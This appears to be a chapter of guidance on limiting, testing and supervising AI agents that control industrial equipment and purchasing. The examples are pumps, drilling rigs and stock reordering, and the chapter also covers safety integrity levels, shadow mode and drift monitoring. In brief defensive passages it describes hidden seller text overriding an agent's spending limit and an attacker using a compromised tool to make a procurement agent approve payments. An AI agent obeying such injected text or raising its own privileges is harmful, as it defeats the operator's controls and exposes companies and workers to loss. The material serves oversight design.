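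An agent's authority should depend first on whether someone can undo its actions. A planner can cancel a scheduled inspection the evening before. In drilling, reducing the weight on the bit does not repair rock that has already cracked. Many actions are reversible only for a while. A retailer can cancel an order for kettles until the supplier loads the lorry, but after that it can recover only what the kettles sell for at a discount.

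The company also needs to know how quickly a bad command would cause harm. If it does damage in 20 seconds and the supervisor needs a minute to understand it, the supervisor can't veto it in time to prevent the damage.

A longer delay helps only if somebody notices the mistake in time. People usually notice an unnecessary inspection because a technician turns up, but they may not notice a missed one until the pump breaks down.

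A company can estimate its worst loss by multiplying the most an agent can lose in a day by the number of days between reviews. A purchasing agent that can spend $5,000 a day can waste $35,000 between weekly reviews. If the company can afford to lose only $10,000, it needs to cap the agent's spending at about $1,400 a day or have a manager review its orders every two days.

Finally, the company should consider who the agent's errors could harm. It may accept frequent small errors that lose only its own money if the savings are larger. It should not accept errors to save money when they could injure a technician or burn down a customer's kitchen.

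The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance written with five other agencies, has a shorter list of factors: potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. Likelihood is the hardest of these to judge for a new agent because it has no record. It is safer to set the agent's initial level of authority based on the consequences alone and raise it later if the record is good.

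### Three decisions and their levels

The table applies the questions to the cooling-water pump, the drilling rig and the online shop of the earlier examples.

| | Schedule an inspection | Raise the weight on bit | Reorder stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it be undone? | Yes, until the technician starts work | The weight, in seconds; cracked rock, no | Yes, until the supplier ships |
| How soon does harm follow? | Days | Seconds to minutes | Weeks |
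| Would anyone notice? | Yes, the planner sees the booking | Not always, since a kick can look like good drilling | Often late, since sales seem to confirm the forecast |
| Worst loss | A wasted visit, or a fault caused by opening the pump | The well and the lives of the crew | The cost of the surplus, less its resale value |
| Who is exposed? | The technician and the production line | The crew | The company, and customers if the goods are unsafe |
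| Authority level | Act unless vetoed | Act without asking within an approved range, ask beyond it | Act without asking below a cap, ask above it |

A veto suits the inspection because the planner has days to object and an unnecessary visit costs only 2,000. The company should still cap the number of bookings. The detector in the earlier example raised 67 alarms a month, or about 15 a week, and drift increased that to about 38. With a cap of 20 a week, the agent would stop within a week of the drift and somebody would have to find out why.

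The same agent should need approval to cancel or postpone an inspection, because wrongly doing so is easy to miss. It should also need approval to shut the pump down, because its alarms alone did not justify a shutdown.

For the weight on bit, the answers alone point to requiring approval for each change, because the worst loss is catastrophic and a driller may misread the signs. But an agent that adjusts the weight every few seconds can't wait for approval each time. The solution is to keep each change small, because the driller can easily reverse an extra 500 lbf on top of 30,000 but may not be able to reverse the effects of an extra 20,000. The drilling team therefore approves a range for each interval of the well, and the agent needs further approval only to go outside it. On an exploration well, where the team knows less about the pressure in the rock, the agent should at first need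 approval for every increase.

The retailer needs to cap reorders against a figure the agent does not influence, such as sales in the same weeks last year. A cap based on the forecast catches a tenfold error but not the promoted kettle, whose forecast rose along with its orders. If last year's sales were 100 a week and the cap is 150% of that, the agent can order for a forecast of 130 by itself, but a buyer has to review the order when the forecast reaches 169 in the third round. A buyer should also review any order that involves a new supplier or a product with safety complaints, whatever its size.

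### Limits the agent cannot change

An instruction such as "never spend more than $1,000" does not reliably limit an LLM agent, because the model can misread it and hidden text from a seller can override it. The six agencies recommend constraints that agents cannot override and a ban on agents changing their own privileges. The limit should therefore be set in the system that carries out the command, such as the PLC or the payment system, and the agent's password should not give it access to the settings there.

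A permitted range limits the set-points an agent can choose, and a second limit controls how fast it can change them. If the agent can add at most 500 lbf of weight on bit per minute, going from 30,000 to 36,000 lbf takes 12 minutes, which gives the driller time to see the torque rise. The speed limit should often depend on the direction of the change, so that an agent that detects stick-slip can reduce the weight quickly. In managed pressure drilling, opening or closing the choke valve can be unsafe, so both need a speed limit.

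An agent can overspend by accident even when each order is capped. With a limit of $1,000 per order, it can place ten $900 orders for the same seals if its record of the first nine is faulty. The payment system should also cap the weekly total.

**Read-only access.** A maintenance agent needs to read vibration data but not write to the pump's programmable logic controller. In an example from CISA and its partners, a predictive maintenance system has read-only access to plant data. An agent with read-only access can't control the pump directly, but it can still affect it by booking a work order, so the limit on bookings is still necessary.

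The agencies prefer designs in which the OT network sends data out of the plant and the agent has no standing connection into that network. An attacker who takes over the agent then has no open route back to the equipment. The agent's data is only as recent as the last transfer, which is good enough for booking inspections but not for adjusting a drill bit.

**Return to conventional control.** CISA and its partners want companies to set thresholds in advance at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. They also advise buyers to specify in the contract when AI features can be disabled, and to keep the power to disable them. The fallback needs as much thought as the agent, because cutting the power may safely stop a robot that moves circuit boards but is dangerous on a well. In the earlier drilling example, the mud exerts 5,200 psi at rest and pumping adds 80. If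 the gas in the rock is at 5,250 psi, switching off the pumps lets gas into the well. The rig should instead return to its ordinary controllers, with set-points that the driller has already accepted.

### When a fixed range is too simple

*Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024) describes a "safety cage", a conventional program that checks every command from the AI and keeps it within safe limits. The report is India's unchanged adoption of a 2024 technical report from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. It also describes two ways in which simple limits fall short.

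Limits can be so tight that the agent adds nothing. If the agent may choose any weight between 30,000 and 31,000 lbf and more weight nearly always improves the score, it will stay at 31,000, which a fixed rule could also do.

The other is that whether a command is safe depends on the state of the equipment, which responds with a delay. A weight of 36,000 lbf may be safe in a clean hole and dangerous in one already full of cuttings, and the cuttings it produces now raise the pressure over the following minutes. Engineers handle this with a barrier function, a rule that becomes stricter as the danger gets closer. If *p* is the pressure in the well and *p*max the pressure at which the rock cracks, a simple version is

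rate of increase of *p* ≤ *a* × (*p*max − *p*).

Let *a* be 0.1 per minute and *p*max be 5,400 psi. At 5,370 psi, the margin is 30 psi and the pressure may rise by at most 3 psi a minute. At 5,390 psi, it may rise by at most 1 psi a minute. As long as the rule holds, the pressure can approach the limit but never cross it.

The guarantee depends on a correct pressure reading, a good model of how the well responds and a correct estimate of the rock's strength. It also covers only disturbances no larger than the engineers assumed. According to the ISO/IEC report, such rules tend to be cautious and do not steer the equipment back to safety, so designers may use them to trigger a switch to a conventional controller.

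### Functional safety and the standards behind it

These limits reduce how often an agent sends a dangerous command. When a dangerous command still gets through, a safety instrumented system has to prevent the accident, using a separate set of sensors, logic and valves or switches. Suppose the cooling water from the earlier example serves a chemical reactor, and the agent slows the pump so much that the reactor overheats. The safety system detects the heat with its own thermometer and closes the valve that feeds the reactor. It does this whether an agent, a person or a broken motor slowed the pump.

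Functional safety is the part of a plant's overall safety that depends on its safety systems working correctly. IEC 61508 is the general standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems. IEC 61511 applies its principles to the process industries, including chemicals, oil and gas. Under both, engineers list the dangerous events, decide how often each would be tolerable, and work out how reliable the safety system has to be.

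They express that reliability as a safety integrity level (SIL). For a system that has to act no more than about once a year, SIL 1 means a chance of between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 that it fails when needed, SIL 2 between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and SIL 3 between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. If the system has to act more often, the standards use the rate of dangerous failures per hour instead.

Hardware often fails at random, and engineers can estimate how often from past failures. Software fails systematically, meaning the same fault appears whenever the same conditions occur. Standards deal with this by requiring developers to write down what the program must do and then check the code against it. A learned model has no such specification, because its behaviour comes from the training data. The ISO/IEC report concludes that mature functional safety standards do not cover AI, and that some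 explicitly forbid it.

The report proposes a way to sort the cases, with "usage levels" that describe how close the AI is to the safety function:

- **Level A.** The AI is part of the safety system. It may decide by itself to close the reactor's valve, or only run diagnostics.
- **Level B.** Engineers use AI to develop the safety system, but it does not run there.
- **Level C.** The AI is outside the safety system but can affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often it has to act.
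- **Level D.** The AI is outside and so well separated that it has no effect on the safety function.

An optimiser that sets the pump's speed is at level C because every bad command places a demand on the safety system. A company that declares the optimiser "not safety-related" would miss this.

The report also divides AI technology into three classes. Existing standards are enough to check class I, and class II needs extra methods. For class III, no adequate methods were known in 2024 at levels A to C. Deep learning models are likely to fall in class II or III, so today it is more practical to put a conventional safety system around equipment that an agent controls.

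ISO and IEC are turning this work into a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. The first part will contain requirements, according to the German standards body DIN, which started its own project on it in February 2025. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes the second part as guidance. Both parts cover AI inside safety functions and conventional safety functions around AI. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* is to give examples of application, but it was still a committee draft when the comment period closed on 11 April 2026. A supplier that advertises an "AI safety certificate" should therefore be able to name the standard and the exact component the certificate covers.

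CISA and its partners write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology (OT), because the models may be unreliable and can produce plausible but false information.

### How the layers multiply, and when they don't

A protection layer stops a dangerous event independently of whatever caused it. If *f* is the number of unsafe commands a year, and the layers fail with probabilities *q*₁ and *q*₂, the expected number of accidents a year is

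*f* × *q*₁ × *q*₂.

Suppose the agent sends one unsafe command a year, and each would cause an accident if nothing stopped it. The safety system fails once in 100 demands and the supervisor once in 10. The expected accident rate is 1 × 1/100 × 1/10 per year, or one accident in 1,000 years. A company with 50 such reactors would expect an accident about every 20 years. These figures are illustrative, and a real supervisor may do worse than one failure in 10.

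The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. Suppose the agent slows the pump because it estimates the reactor's temperature at 80°C when it is really 110°C. A supervisor who sees only the agent's display also sees 80°C and has no reason to step in. The supervisor then fails every time the agent does, and the accident rate rises to one in 100 years. Adding a second supervisor at the same screen would not lower that rate.

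| Arrangement | Calculation | One accident in about |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor and safety system both independent | 1 × 0.01 × 0.1 | 1,000 years |
| Supervisor has a separate gauge that reveals half the unsafe commands | 1 × 0.01 × (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) | 180 years |
| Supervisor sees only the agent's display | 1 × 0.01 × 1 | 100 years |
| Supervisor independent, but a sensor shared with the safety system causes 10% of unsafe commands | 1 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01) × 0.1 | 92 years |

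The last row is the most worrying, because sharing a thermometer can look like a sensible saving. When the thermometer reads low, the agent slows the pump and the safety system doesn't detect the problem. The shared thermometer causes only one in ten unsafe commands, but it makes the arrangement about 11 times as dangerous as the one in the first row. Improving the safety system so that it failed only once in 1,000 demands would raise the last row's figure only from 92 years to about 99. A separate thermometer would raise it to 1,000.

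A company that doubts its supervisor can leave that layer out of the calculation. To keep the figure at one accident in 1,000 years, it then needs a safety system that fails only once in 1,000 demands, or an agent that sends an unsafe command only once in ten years. Tighter ranges and speed limits can make unsafe commands rarer, but IEC 61511 does not allow engineers to assume a dangerous failure rate below 0.00001 an hour, or about one failure in 11 years, for an ordinary control system that does not itself meet the standard. The same limit should apply to an agent that is part of such a system, whatever its vendor claims.

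### What the security agencies advise

In December 2025, CISA and its partners published guidance on machine learning and language models in OT. They first ask whether a company needs AI at all, since an established technology may do the job with less risk. Their example is a fictional company considering AI for maintaining an industrial generator.

The company wants to detect failures 30 days ahead. To do this, it needs past sensor readings and maintenance records. It must protect this data and log any access to it. Data collection can use at most 80% of the network's bandwidth. False alarms must be rare, and alerts must include enough context for an operator to act on them. The project counts as a success if downtime falls by 25%, maintenance costs fall by 15% and overall equipment effectiveness rises by 10%.

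The example is a useful template because the company writes down its targets before it buys anything. The only risk listed is replacing equipment too early, but a real assessment should also cover missed failures, which could cost far more. It should also specify how many false alarms count as "rare", since a false-flag rate of only 5% made most alarms wrong in the pump example.

The targets may not be consistent with each other either. Overall equipment effectiveness is the share of time a machine is available, multiplied by its relative speed and by the share of its output that is good. If speed and quality stay the same, a 25% cut in downtime raises effectiveness by 10% only for a generator that is down about 29% of the time. For one that is down 8% of the time, the same cut raises availability from 92% to 94%, which increases effectiveness by about 2%.

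The agencies advise companies to limit AI's active control of OT without a human in the loop, because of safety concerns and delays. If the AI only makes recommendations, they suggest putting these through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. The guidance is voluntary and doesn't forbid such control, so a company can run a closed-loop drilling agent without contradicting it, but it should be able to explain what replaces the human in the loop.

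On 30 April 2026, the US National Security Agency announced joint guidance on agentic AI (NSA, 2026), which mainly concerns LLM agents in IT systems. It is stricter, advising that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and should never give an agent broad or unrestricted access.

In one of its scenarios, a company lets an agent much like a purchasing agent handle procurement approvals and messages to suppliers. To avoid delays, the company gives it wide access to the finance system, email and contracts, and checks these permissions only at the start. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses, and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because every action carries the agent's identity. A spending cap would have limited the loss, and a separate approval for changed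 contracts might have prevented part of it.

The agencies want an agent's designers or operators, never the agent, to decide when it needs human approval. They recommend approval before any high-impact action, credentials that expire when a job is done, and "graduated autonomy", in which a company gradually gives an agent more freedom and withdraws it after failures. For actions with moderate stakes, they suggest having several agents approve together. Because agents on the same model can miss the same problems, as they did in Anthropic's office shop, the approving agents should at least run on different models and check different data.

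In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated its advice that organisations begin with clearly defined, lower-risk uses. In August, after an incident that it linked to misaligned goals, the directorate (2026) also told individuals to use agents only for low-risk tasks and not to give them broad decision-making authority.

By that standard, an LLM agent may reorder a familiar product from a familiar supplier if the order is below a cap. It should not choose new suppliers by itself or directly control a drill bit. Specialised optimisers on rigs are outside the main scope of the April guidance, but the company still has to consider the December advice on active control.

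### Does approval defeat the purpose?

Companies that use agents can reasonably object that requiring a person to approve every step removes the benefit. If an agent changed a set-point every ten seconds, a driller would have to approve 4,320 changes in a 12-hour shift. A retailer approving 20,000 reorders a day at 30 seconds each would need about 21 buyers who did nothing else. In SLB's campaign of 12 wells, a company that only let the agent give advice would have given up the 25% gain in drilling speed, if the rock was comparable.

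Human control can also add risks. The ISO/IEC report that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted gives the example of a driver who does not know there is black ice on the road, sees no reason for the automated car to go so slowly, and takes over. The driller who puts back the weight that an agent removed makes the same mistake.

Bounded autonomy, in which people approve a range and the agent acts freely inside it, answers much of the objection. The driller might approve eight intervals in a shift instead of 4,320 set-points. The buyer might see only the 1% of orders above the cap, or 200 a day, which would take under two hours to review. CISA and its partners suggest bringing a person back in at certain points, such as when a value crosses a safety threshold or a reading from an alternative sensor warrants it. A request triggered this way gives the person a specific reason to look closely,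 unlike the 3,000th routine request of a shift.

The risk in this arrangement is that the drilling team chooses the wrong limits. Limits also tend to widen, because each extension brings a visible gain while the added danger is hard to see. A company can track how much of the time its agent is at a limit. If the weight on bit is at its maximum for 90% of a shift, the range may be too tight, or the agent's objective may omit a downside, such as the cuttings that MSE doesn't account for. The six agencies recommend prioritizing the review of cases in which a limit stopped an agent or a person refused its request. The drilling team should do that review before it raises the maximum.

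## Testing before release and measuring the benefit

Limits reduce the damage a bad agent can do, but they don't show whether an agent works well. A company tests this in stages, from past data to real equipment, and stops if a stage exposes a serious fault. Two trials published in 2022 went through several of these stages. Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese supplier of control systems, described an agent that ran a distillation column for the chemical company JSR. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that ran the cooling plant of large buildings. Both agents used reinforcement learning, in which software learns from experience which actions earn the best score.

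### Tests that leave the plant alone

In a replay, engineers feed the agent past readings and compare its choices with what people did at the time. This takes few resources and quickly exposes bad data. Luo and colleagues found stuck sensors, sensors whose readings jumped, and readings in different units from the limits set for them.

A replay can't show the result of an action that nobody took. The old controller at Luo's sites followed fixed rules and made many of the same choices all year. The first models therefore learned to predict energy use from conditions such as the weather, without taking the set-points into account. Their predictions were accurate but useless for choosing a set-point. The engineers caught this by changing one action at a time, with everything else fixed, and checking whether the predicted energy use changed as it should. In one range of mild weather, for instance,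 two chillers use more energy than one at a cooling load of 200 tons and less at 800. The average error over a few dozen such relationships became the main factor in deciding whether to release a new model. A model that fails these checks should not proceed, however well it predicts past energy use.

Savings estimated from past data also depend heavily on the analyst's assumptions. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) estimates that one site could have saved between 13.4 and 82.1 MWh in 2023, depending on which proposed actions count as acceptable.

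A simulator lets engineers see what the agent's own actions would lead to, including actions too dangerous to try on a real plant. Yokogawa built one from the column's design data and trained the agent in it before using the agent on the plant. *LC-Opt* (Naug, Guillen and colleagues, 2025) offers a public simulator of the cooling system of Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, so that developers can compare agents on the same system. But a simulator contains only what its builders put in, and an agent may learn to exploit their mistakes. Engineers should therefore vary the uncertain numbers in the simulator, such as the strength of the rock or the delay in a valve. If the agent breaks a safety limit anywhere in the plausible range, the release should stop.

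In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the agent sends its commands to the real controller while a simulator stands in for the pump or the rig. This tests timing, units and the handover to conventional control. Luo's agent had a minute to choose from up to 100,000 combinations of settings, so an agent that was quick enough on a developer's computer might have been too slow at the site. The test can't show how worn equipment behaves. The release should stop if the controller accepts a set-point outside its range, or if unplugging the agent's network cable does not restore conventional control.

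### Why shadow mode is not enough

In shadow mode, the agent receives live data and the company records its decisions without carrying them out. The agent has to deal with missing readings, unusual weather and other real conditions at the plant, and experienced operators can judge its choices. A proposal they consider dangerous, or a disagreement nobody can explain, is a reason to stop.

In shadow mode, the agent is never tested on the states its own decisions would produce. The plant's next state is *s*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ), where *s*ₜ is the current state and *a*ₜ is the action taken, which is always the operator's.

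Suppose the cooling-water pump has a target of 5 bar. The agent assumes that a 10 rpm change moves the pressure by 0.1 bar, but it actually moves it by 0.25. When the gauge shows 5.2 bar, the agent proposes slowing the pump by 20 rpm. An engineer who reviews the log will think this is reasonable. In closed loop, the cut lowers the pressure by 0.5 bar, to 4.7. The agent then adds 30 rpm and the pressure rises to 5.45. It cuts 45 rpm and the pressure falls to about 4.3. Each error is 1.5 times the last, and two steps later the pressure is below the 4 bar minimum. Even a year in shadow mode would not have revealed this, because the operator kept bringing the pressure back to the target.

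Similarly, if a shop's buyer places the real orders, the agent starts each week with the stock left by the buyer's orders, so a feedback loop between promotions and forecasts never develops.

The exception is a failure predictor, whose alarms shadow mode can test almost completely because a bearing wears out whether or not software has raised an alarm. Shadow mode is also the best chance to count correct alarms, because no one acts on them to prevent the predicted breakdowns. This works only if the planner does not see the alarms, so a company shouldn't do it where a breakdown could hurt someone.

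### Letting the agent act

The next stage is to carry out the agent's decisions one at a time, with a person approving each. According to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, operators at JSR's plant at first typed the agent's valve settings into the control system themselves. Each approved action tests the agent's model against the real plant. If the first one moves the pressure 0.5 bar when the agent predicted 0.2, it has revealed a fault that shadow mode missed, and the company should stop and correct the model.

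Approval slows the agent down and filters out its worst ideas, so a good record at this stage is weak evidence of how it will behave alone. The agent's own explanations are not a reliable basis for approval either. Naug and colleagues publish sample outputs in which a small language model comments on a server cabinet far below its temperature goal of about 40°C. The model describes possible undercooling in one explanation and possible overcooling in a longer one. Overcooling is correct because the cabinet is too cold.

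In a limited-autonomy trial, the agent runs one machine within a narrow range for a short period, with the conventional controls ready. The agent at JSR ran a single column from 17 January to 21 February 2022, at the end of an 18-month project, and the plant's existing interlocks remained in place to block unsafe operations. Such a trial shows how the agent handles the consequences of its own actions at full speed, but not what it would do in another season or after a rare fault. If the agent triggers a safety system even once, the trial should pause until engineers know why.

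Wider release then shows how agents affect one another, for example when two draw on the same steam supply. It also exposes every site to the same fault at once, so a company should add sites in batches and wait between batches. A problem at one site should stop the next batch, and if the cause is in the shared software, the earlier sites should also return to conventional control.

### How many clean runs are enough

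Suppose an agent has completed *n* independent runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p* per run, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

If an agent completes n independent test runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. After 300 clean runs, the failure rate could still be 1%, or 200 bad orders a day for a retailer that places 20,000 reorders daily. Showing that the rate is no higher than one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs. If one of the 300 runs fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/300, or 1.6%. If engineers then fix the fault, they have to restart the count because they are testing a new version.

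Benchmarks are too small to show that an agent rarely fails. An agent that completed all 141 of the original AssetOpsBench tasks could still fail about 2% of the time in real work, even if the tasks were a random sample of that work.

For equipment that runs continuously, the calculation uses hours instead of runs. JSR's 840 hours (35 days) without a failure give an upper bound of 3/840 per hour, or one failure every 280 hours. Taken alone, this result rules out only an agent that fails more often than about once in 12 days. A year without a failure would rule out a rate of more than three failures a year. To show that the rate is no higher than 0.00001 an hour, the lowest that engineers may assume for an ordinary control system under IEC 61511, a company would need 300,000 hours without a failure, or about 34 years.

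Even these figures are optimistic, because the hours are not independent. Five weeks of one winter at one plant test the same few conditions repeatedly. A simulator can produce 30,000 runs in a night, but those runs put an upper limit only on the failure rate in the simulator. The separate safety system is so important because a company can rarely prove by testing alone that an agent is safe enough without one.

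### Did the agent cause the gain?

The easiest way to measure benefit is to compare results before and after the agent was installed. The main saving reported for JSR's column comes from such a comparison. Operators had adjusted two valves by hand because conventional automation could not cope with sudden changes in the weather, and the agent took over both. JSR's business, by then called ENEOS Materials, formally adopted the agent after almost a year of use, a period that included a maintenance shutdown. Yokogawa (2023) reported 40% less steam than under manual control, referring to the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level. If the manual figures come from before the shutdown, cleaner equipment may explain part of the saving.

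In drilling, crews usually get faster as they learn a field. Suppose the first well takes 20 days and each later one takes 4% less time than the one before. The first five wells average 18.5 days and the next five average 15.1. A company that switched on an agent at the sixth well would record an 18% reduction in average drilling time even if the agent did nothing. Easier geology can also produce an apparent gain. If a bit drills soft rock twice as fast as hard rock, wells that are 30% soft take about 10% less time than wells that are 10% soft. A more experienced crew that arrives in the same month as the agent can also shorten drilling times.

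A company can reduce some of these problems by comparing each well the agent drills with a similar well drilled nearby at about the same time without it. Both wells then benefit from what the crews have learned. But engineers can match wells only on what they have measured, and a manager who gives the agent to the best crew biases the comparison. A small sample, such as the five wells at Peregrino behind SLB's figure, also makes the result less reliable. If the drilling times of similar wells vary with a standard deviation of 15%, the difference between the averages of two groups of five has a standard error of 15% × √(2/5), or about 9.5%. An agent with no effect would then appear to produce a gain of 10% or more about one time in seven.

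Another design alternates periods with the agent on and off, so the plant serves as its own comparison. Luo and colleagues did this at a university's chiller plant and at a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Control switched daily between the agent and a rule-based controller from Trane, the equipment company that took part in the trial. Because a week has an odd number of days, each controller ran on every day of the week over two weeks. The team dropped the first two hours after each switch, when the previous controller's choices still affected the plant, and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load. Over three months at each site, the agent used about 9% less energy at the university and about 13% less at the complex.

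This is much stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison, and Trane's engineers had tuned the old controller beforehand, which made it harder to beat. But the saving was smaller in hot weather and at high load, when the equipment runs near its capacity and leaves the agent few choices, so the average may not hold for a whole year. The team also fixed software during the trial, so the figures cover more than one version of the agent. The people who ran the trial worked for the companies that built the two controllers.

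The two discarded hours matter because each period can affect the next. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (2022) analyses a model of trials with this carryover. When the analyst ignores it, the error shrinks no faster than in inverse proportion to the cube root of the trial's length, so halving the error takes a trial at least eight times as long. Dropping the data after each switch reduces the problem. Precision also depends on the number of switches, as *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) explains. A three-month trial has about 90 periods if it switches daily and three if it switches monthly.

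Alternating between periods with the agent on and off is a poor way to measure its benefit when its effects last. A bearing that the maintenance agent replaces on Monday is still new on Tuesday, when the agent is off, so Tuesday's results partly reflect the agent's work. *Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (2024) warns against alternation where such carryover is strong, switching is expensive or the system changes quickly.

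For pumps, random assignment is better. Of the 1,000 pumps in the earlier example, 20 break down each month. The company assigns 500 at random to the agent, which on average balances age, load and crew between the two groups. If the agent prevents half the breakdowns, the company can expect 5 among the agent's pumps and 10 among the rest in the first month, a gap that chance could easily produce. After six months, it can expect 30 and 60. The standard error of that difference is about √90, or 9.5, so chance is unlikely to produce a gap of 30.

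### When shoppers compete for the same stock

Randomising customers does not reliably measure a recommender's effect on total sales when both groups buy from the same limited stock. Suppose a retailer has 100 kettles, and each half of its customers would normally buy 50. It shows one half a new recommender, which raises that half's demand to 80 and total demand to 130. If the kettles sell in proportion to demand, the first group gets about 62 and the second about 38. The test shows a 60% increase, but the retailer has sold 100 kettles, the same number it would have sold without the recommender.

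*When Does Interference Matter?* (2024) describes this problem for online marketplaces, where one customer's booking changes what the next customer can choose. In an experiment with Airbnb fees, *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (2020) found that bias from interference accounted for at least 32.6% of the estimated effect. Other studies cited in *Interference, Bias, and Variance in Two-Sided Marketplace Experimentation* (2021) found a bias as large as the effect.

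A retailer can randomise products instead of customers. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (Missault, Masoero and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers from Amazon and two universities, describes a method that also switches the change being tested on and off for each product over time. A fixed share of products has the change at every step, and each product has it equally often. Because every shopper and search engine sees the same version of a product at any one time, the test also captures effects that pass through search rankings. The method assumes that changing one product does not affect the sales of another. This is false for competing products, such as rival kettles, so the retailer should switch all the kettles together.

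Agents that order stock are also difficult to test, because stock bought in one period can last into later ones. Chen, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Designs for Multi-Item Multi-Period Inventory Control*, compared two demand forecasters that share a warehouse. When the forecasts differed mainly in their average level, switching all products back and forth between the forecasters tended to understate the benefit of the better one, and dividing the products between them tended to overstate it. A retailer that runs both tests can then expect the true benefit to lie between the two results. This does not hold when the forecasts differ mainly in how widely their errors spread, because switching then usually overstates the benefit and dividing the products has little bias in a large test. The analysis also assumes instant delivery, which few retailers have.

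Past data cannot easily replace a live test. Once a kettle model sells out, for example, the sales record no longer shows how many people wanted it, or whether they bought another model or left.

### What has followed since 2022

ENEOS Materials still uses its agent, which keeps the liquid level within about 5% of the target, and the staff hope to reach 2%. Yokogawa has since deployed agents at a larger plant, the Fadhili gas plant of the Saudi oil company Aramco. Yokogawa (2025) announced in October that several coordinated agents were controlling the removal of acid gases there. It trained them in a simulator and introduced them in three phases. In the initial results, the plant used 10 to 15% less steam and amine, the liquid that absorbs the gases, and about 5% less power. Yokogawa names no baseline and says that a detailed evaluation was still under way, so these figures are weaker evidence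 than those from the cooling trials.

For cooling, *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites savings of 14 to 21% that Zhan and colleagues reported in 2025 from a working data centre. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats the 2022 trials as two field experiments, not as evidence of a broad and lasting rollout. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from deployments, and that researchers who report accurate forecasts rarely measure the energy saved. A buyer can reasonably expect learned control to save energy on a suitable plant, but should measure the saving on its own equipment before paying for the system.

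### Watching for drift and testing again

A plant keeps changing after testing ends. At Luo's sites, scale and dirt gradually made the chillers less efficient, and temperature sensors drifted out of calibration. When a technician cleaned or recalibrated equipment, the readings jumped. Good maintenance can therefore disrupt an agent that has adapted to an inaccurate sensor.

Some checks take almost no effort. When only one chiller is running, the water leaving it should be the same temperature as the water in the common pipe it feeds. Luo and colleagues plotted one temperature against the other and could see the drift. An operating company can automate the comparison and raise an alarm when the gap exceeds, say, half a degree.

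Prediction errors need a more careful rule, because they vary from day to day. One standard method keeps a running total,

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *e*ₜ − 0.5),

where *e*ₜ is the day's error divided by its usual standard deviation. The subtraction keeps ordinary variation from building up. If energy use starts to run one standard deviation above the prediction, the total grows by about 0.5 a day and passes an alarm level of 4 in about eight days. If nothing has changed and the errors are independent and normally distributed, a false alarm comes only about once a year.

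Retraining can prevent this check from detecting drift. Luo's team retrained its model every day, so its predictions could follow a sensor that was slowly becoming less accurate. The company also needs a measure that the model does not adjust to, such as a separate gauge. It can also switch back to the old controller on one randomly chosen day in 20, if that is safe, to see whether the saving is still there.

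Some changes should restart the tests without waiting for an alarm. How far back to go depends on what has changed:

| Change | Where to restart |
|---|---|
| New model version, or new instructions for an LLM agent | Replay, then every later stage, with shorter trials if the results match |
| New pump, drill bit or other major equipment | Simulation with the new equipment's data |
| New controller software | Hardware in the loop |
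| Replaced or recalibrated sensor | Shadow mode for a few days |
| New supplier or online shop | Shadow mode, then approval of the first orders |
| Wider limits | Simulation of the new range, then approval of each action in it |

The operating company can follow such a list only if it knows that something has changed. Yokogawa announced in 2023 that the same control model stayed in use after engineers modified the plant during a shutdown. In another account, it says that a new, more stable version began running in April 2022, after that shutdown. Both may be true if "the same model" means the same design with new settings, but those settings determine how the valves move. A buyer should have the vendor number every version, announce each change in advance and keep the previous version ready to restore.

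## Keeping people able to supervise and take over

Testing can rarely prove that an agent is safe without supervision, so companies usually count on a supervisor to notice trouble and take over. The earlier calculation of protection layers used a supervisor failure rate of one in ten. A real supervisor can match that rate only with information that doesn't come from the agent, enough time, recent practice, the authority to stop production, and managers who don't punish people for using that authority.

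### What to show the supervisor and when to allow a stop

An agent may raise no alarm when it meets conditions its training data did not cover. *AI on the fast track*, from Norway's offshore safety regulator Havtil, describes this risk in an article on a review that the risk-management company DNV carried out for the regulator. The manual override and the other barriers that people activate are then useless unless someone notices the danger in another way. A driller can detect a kick, an unwanted flow of fluid into the well, by watching the level in the mud tanks, as long as the screen shows the measurement itself and not the agent's estimate. DNV expects the lack of such independent detection to limit where companies can safely use AI.

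The authority to stop production has to cover stops that turn out to be unnecessary. Suppose a rig costs $300,000 a day, so an hour's stop costs $12,500, and a blowout would cost $50 million. By the same rule as for the pumps, a stop is worth its cost when the chance that it prevents a blowout is above 12,500/50,000,000, or 1 in 4,000. Counting the crew's lives lowers that threshold further. A driller who follows the rule will nearly always find afterwards that the well was fine. If the manager asks for an explanation after every stop but never after a decision to carry on, drillers will learn to wait until they are sure.

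### A time budget for taking over

A supervisor can prevent the harm only if

time to notice + time to diagnose + time to act < time until harm.

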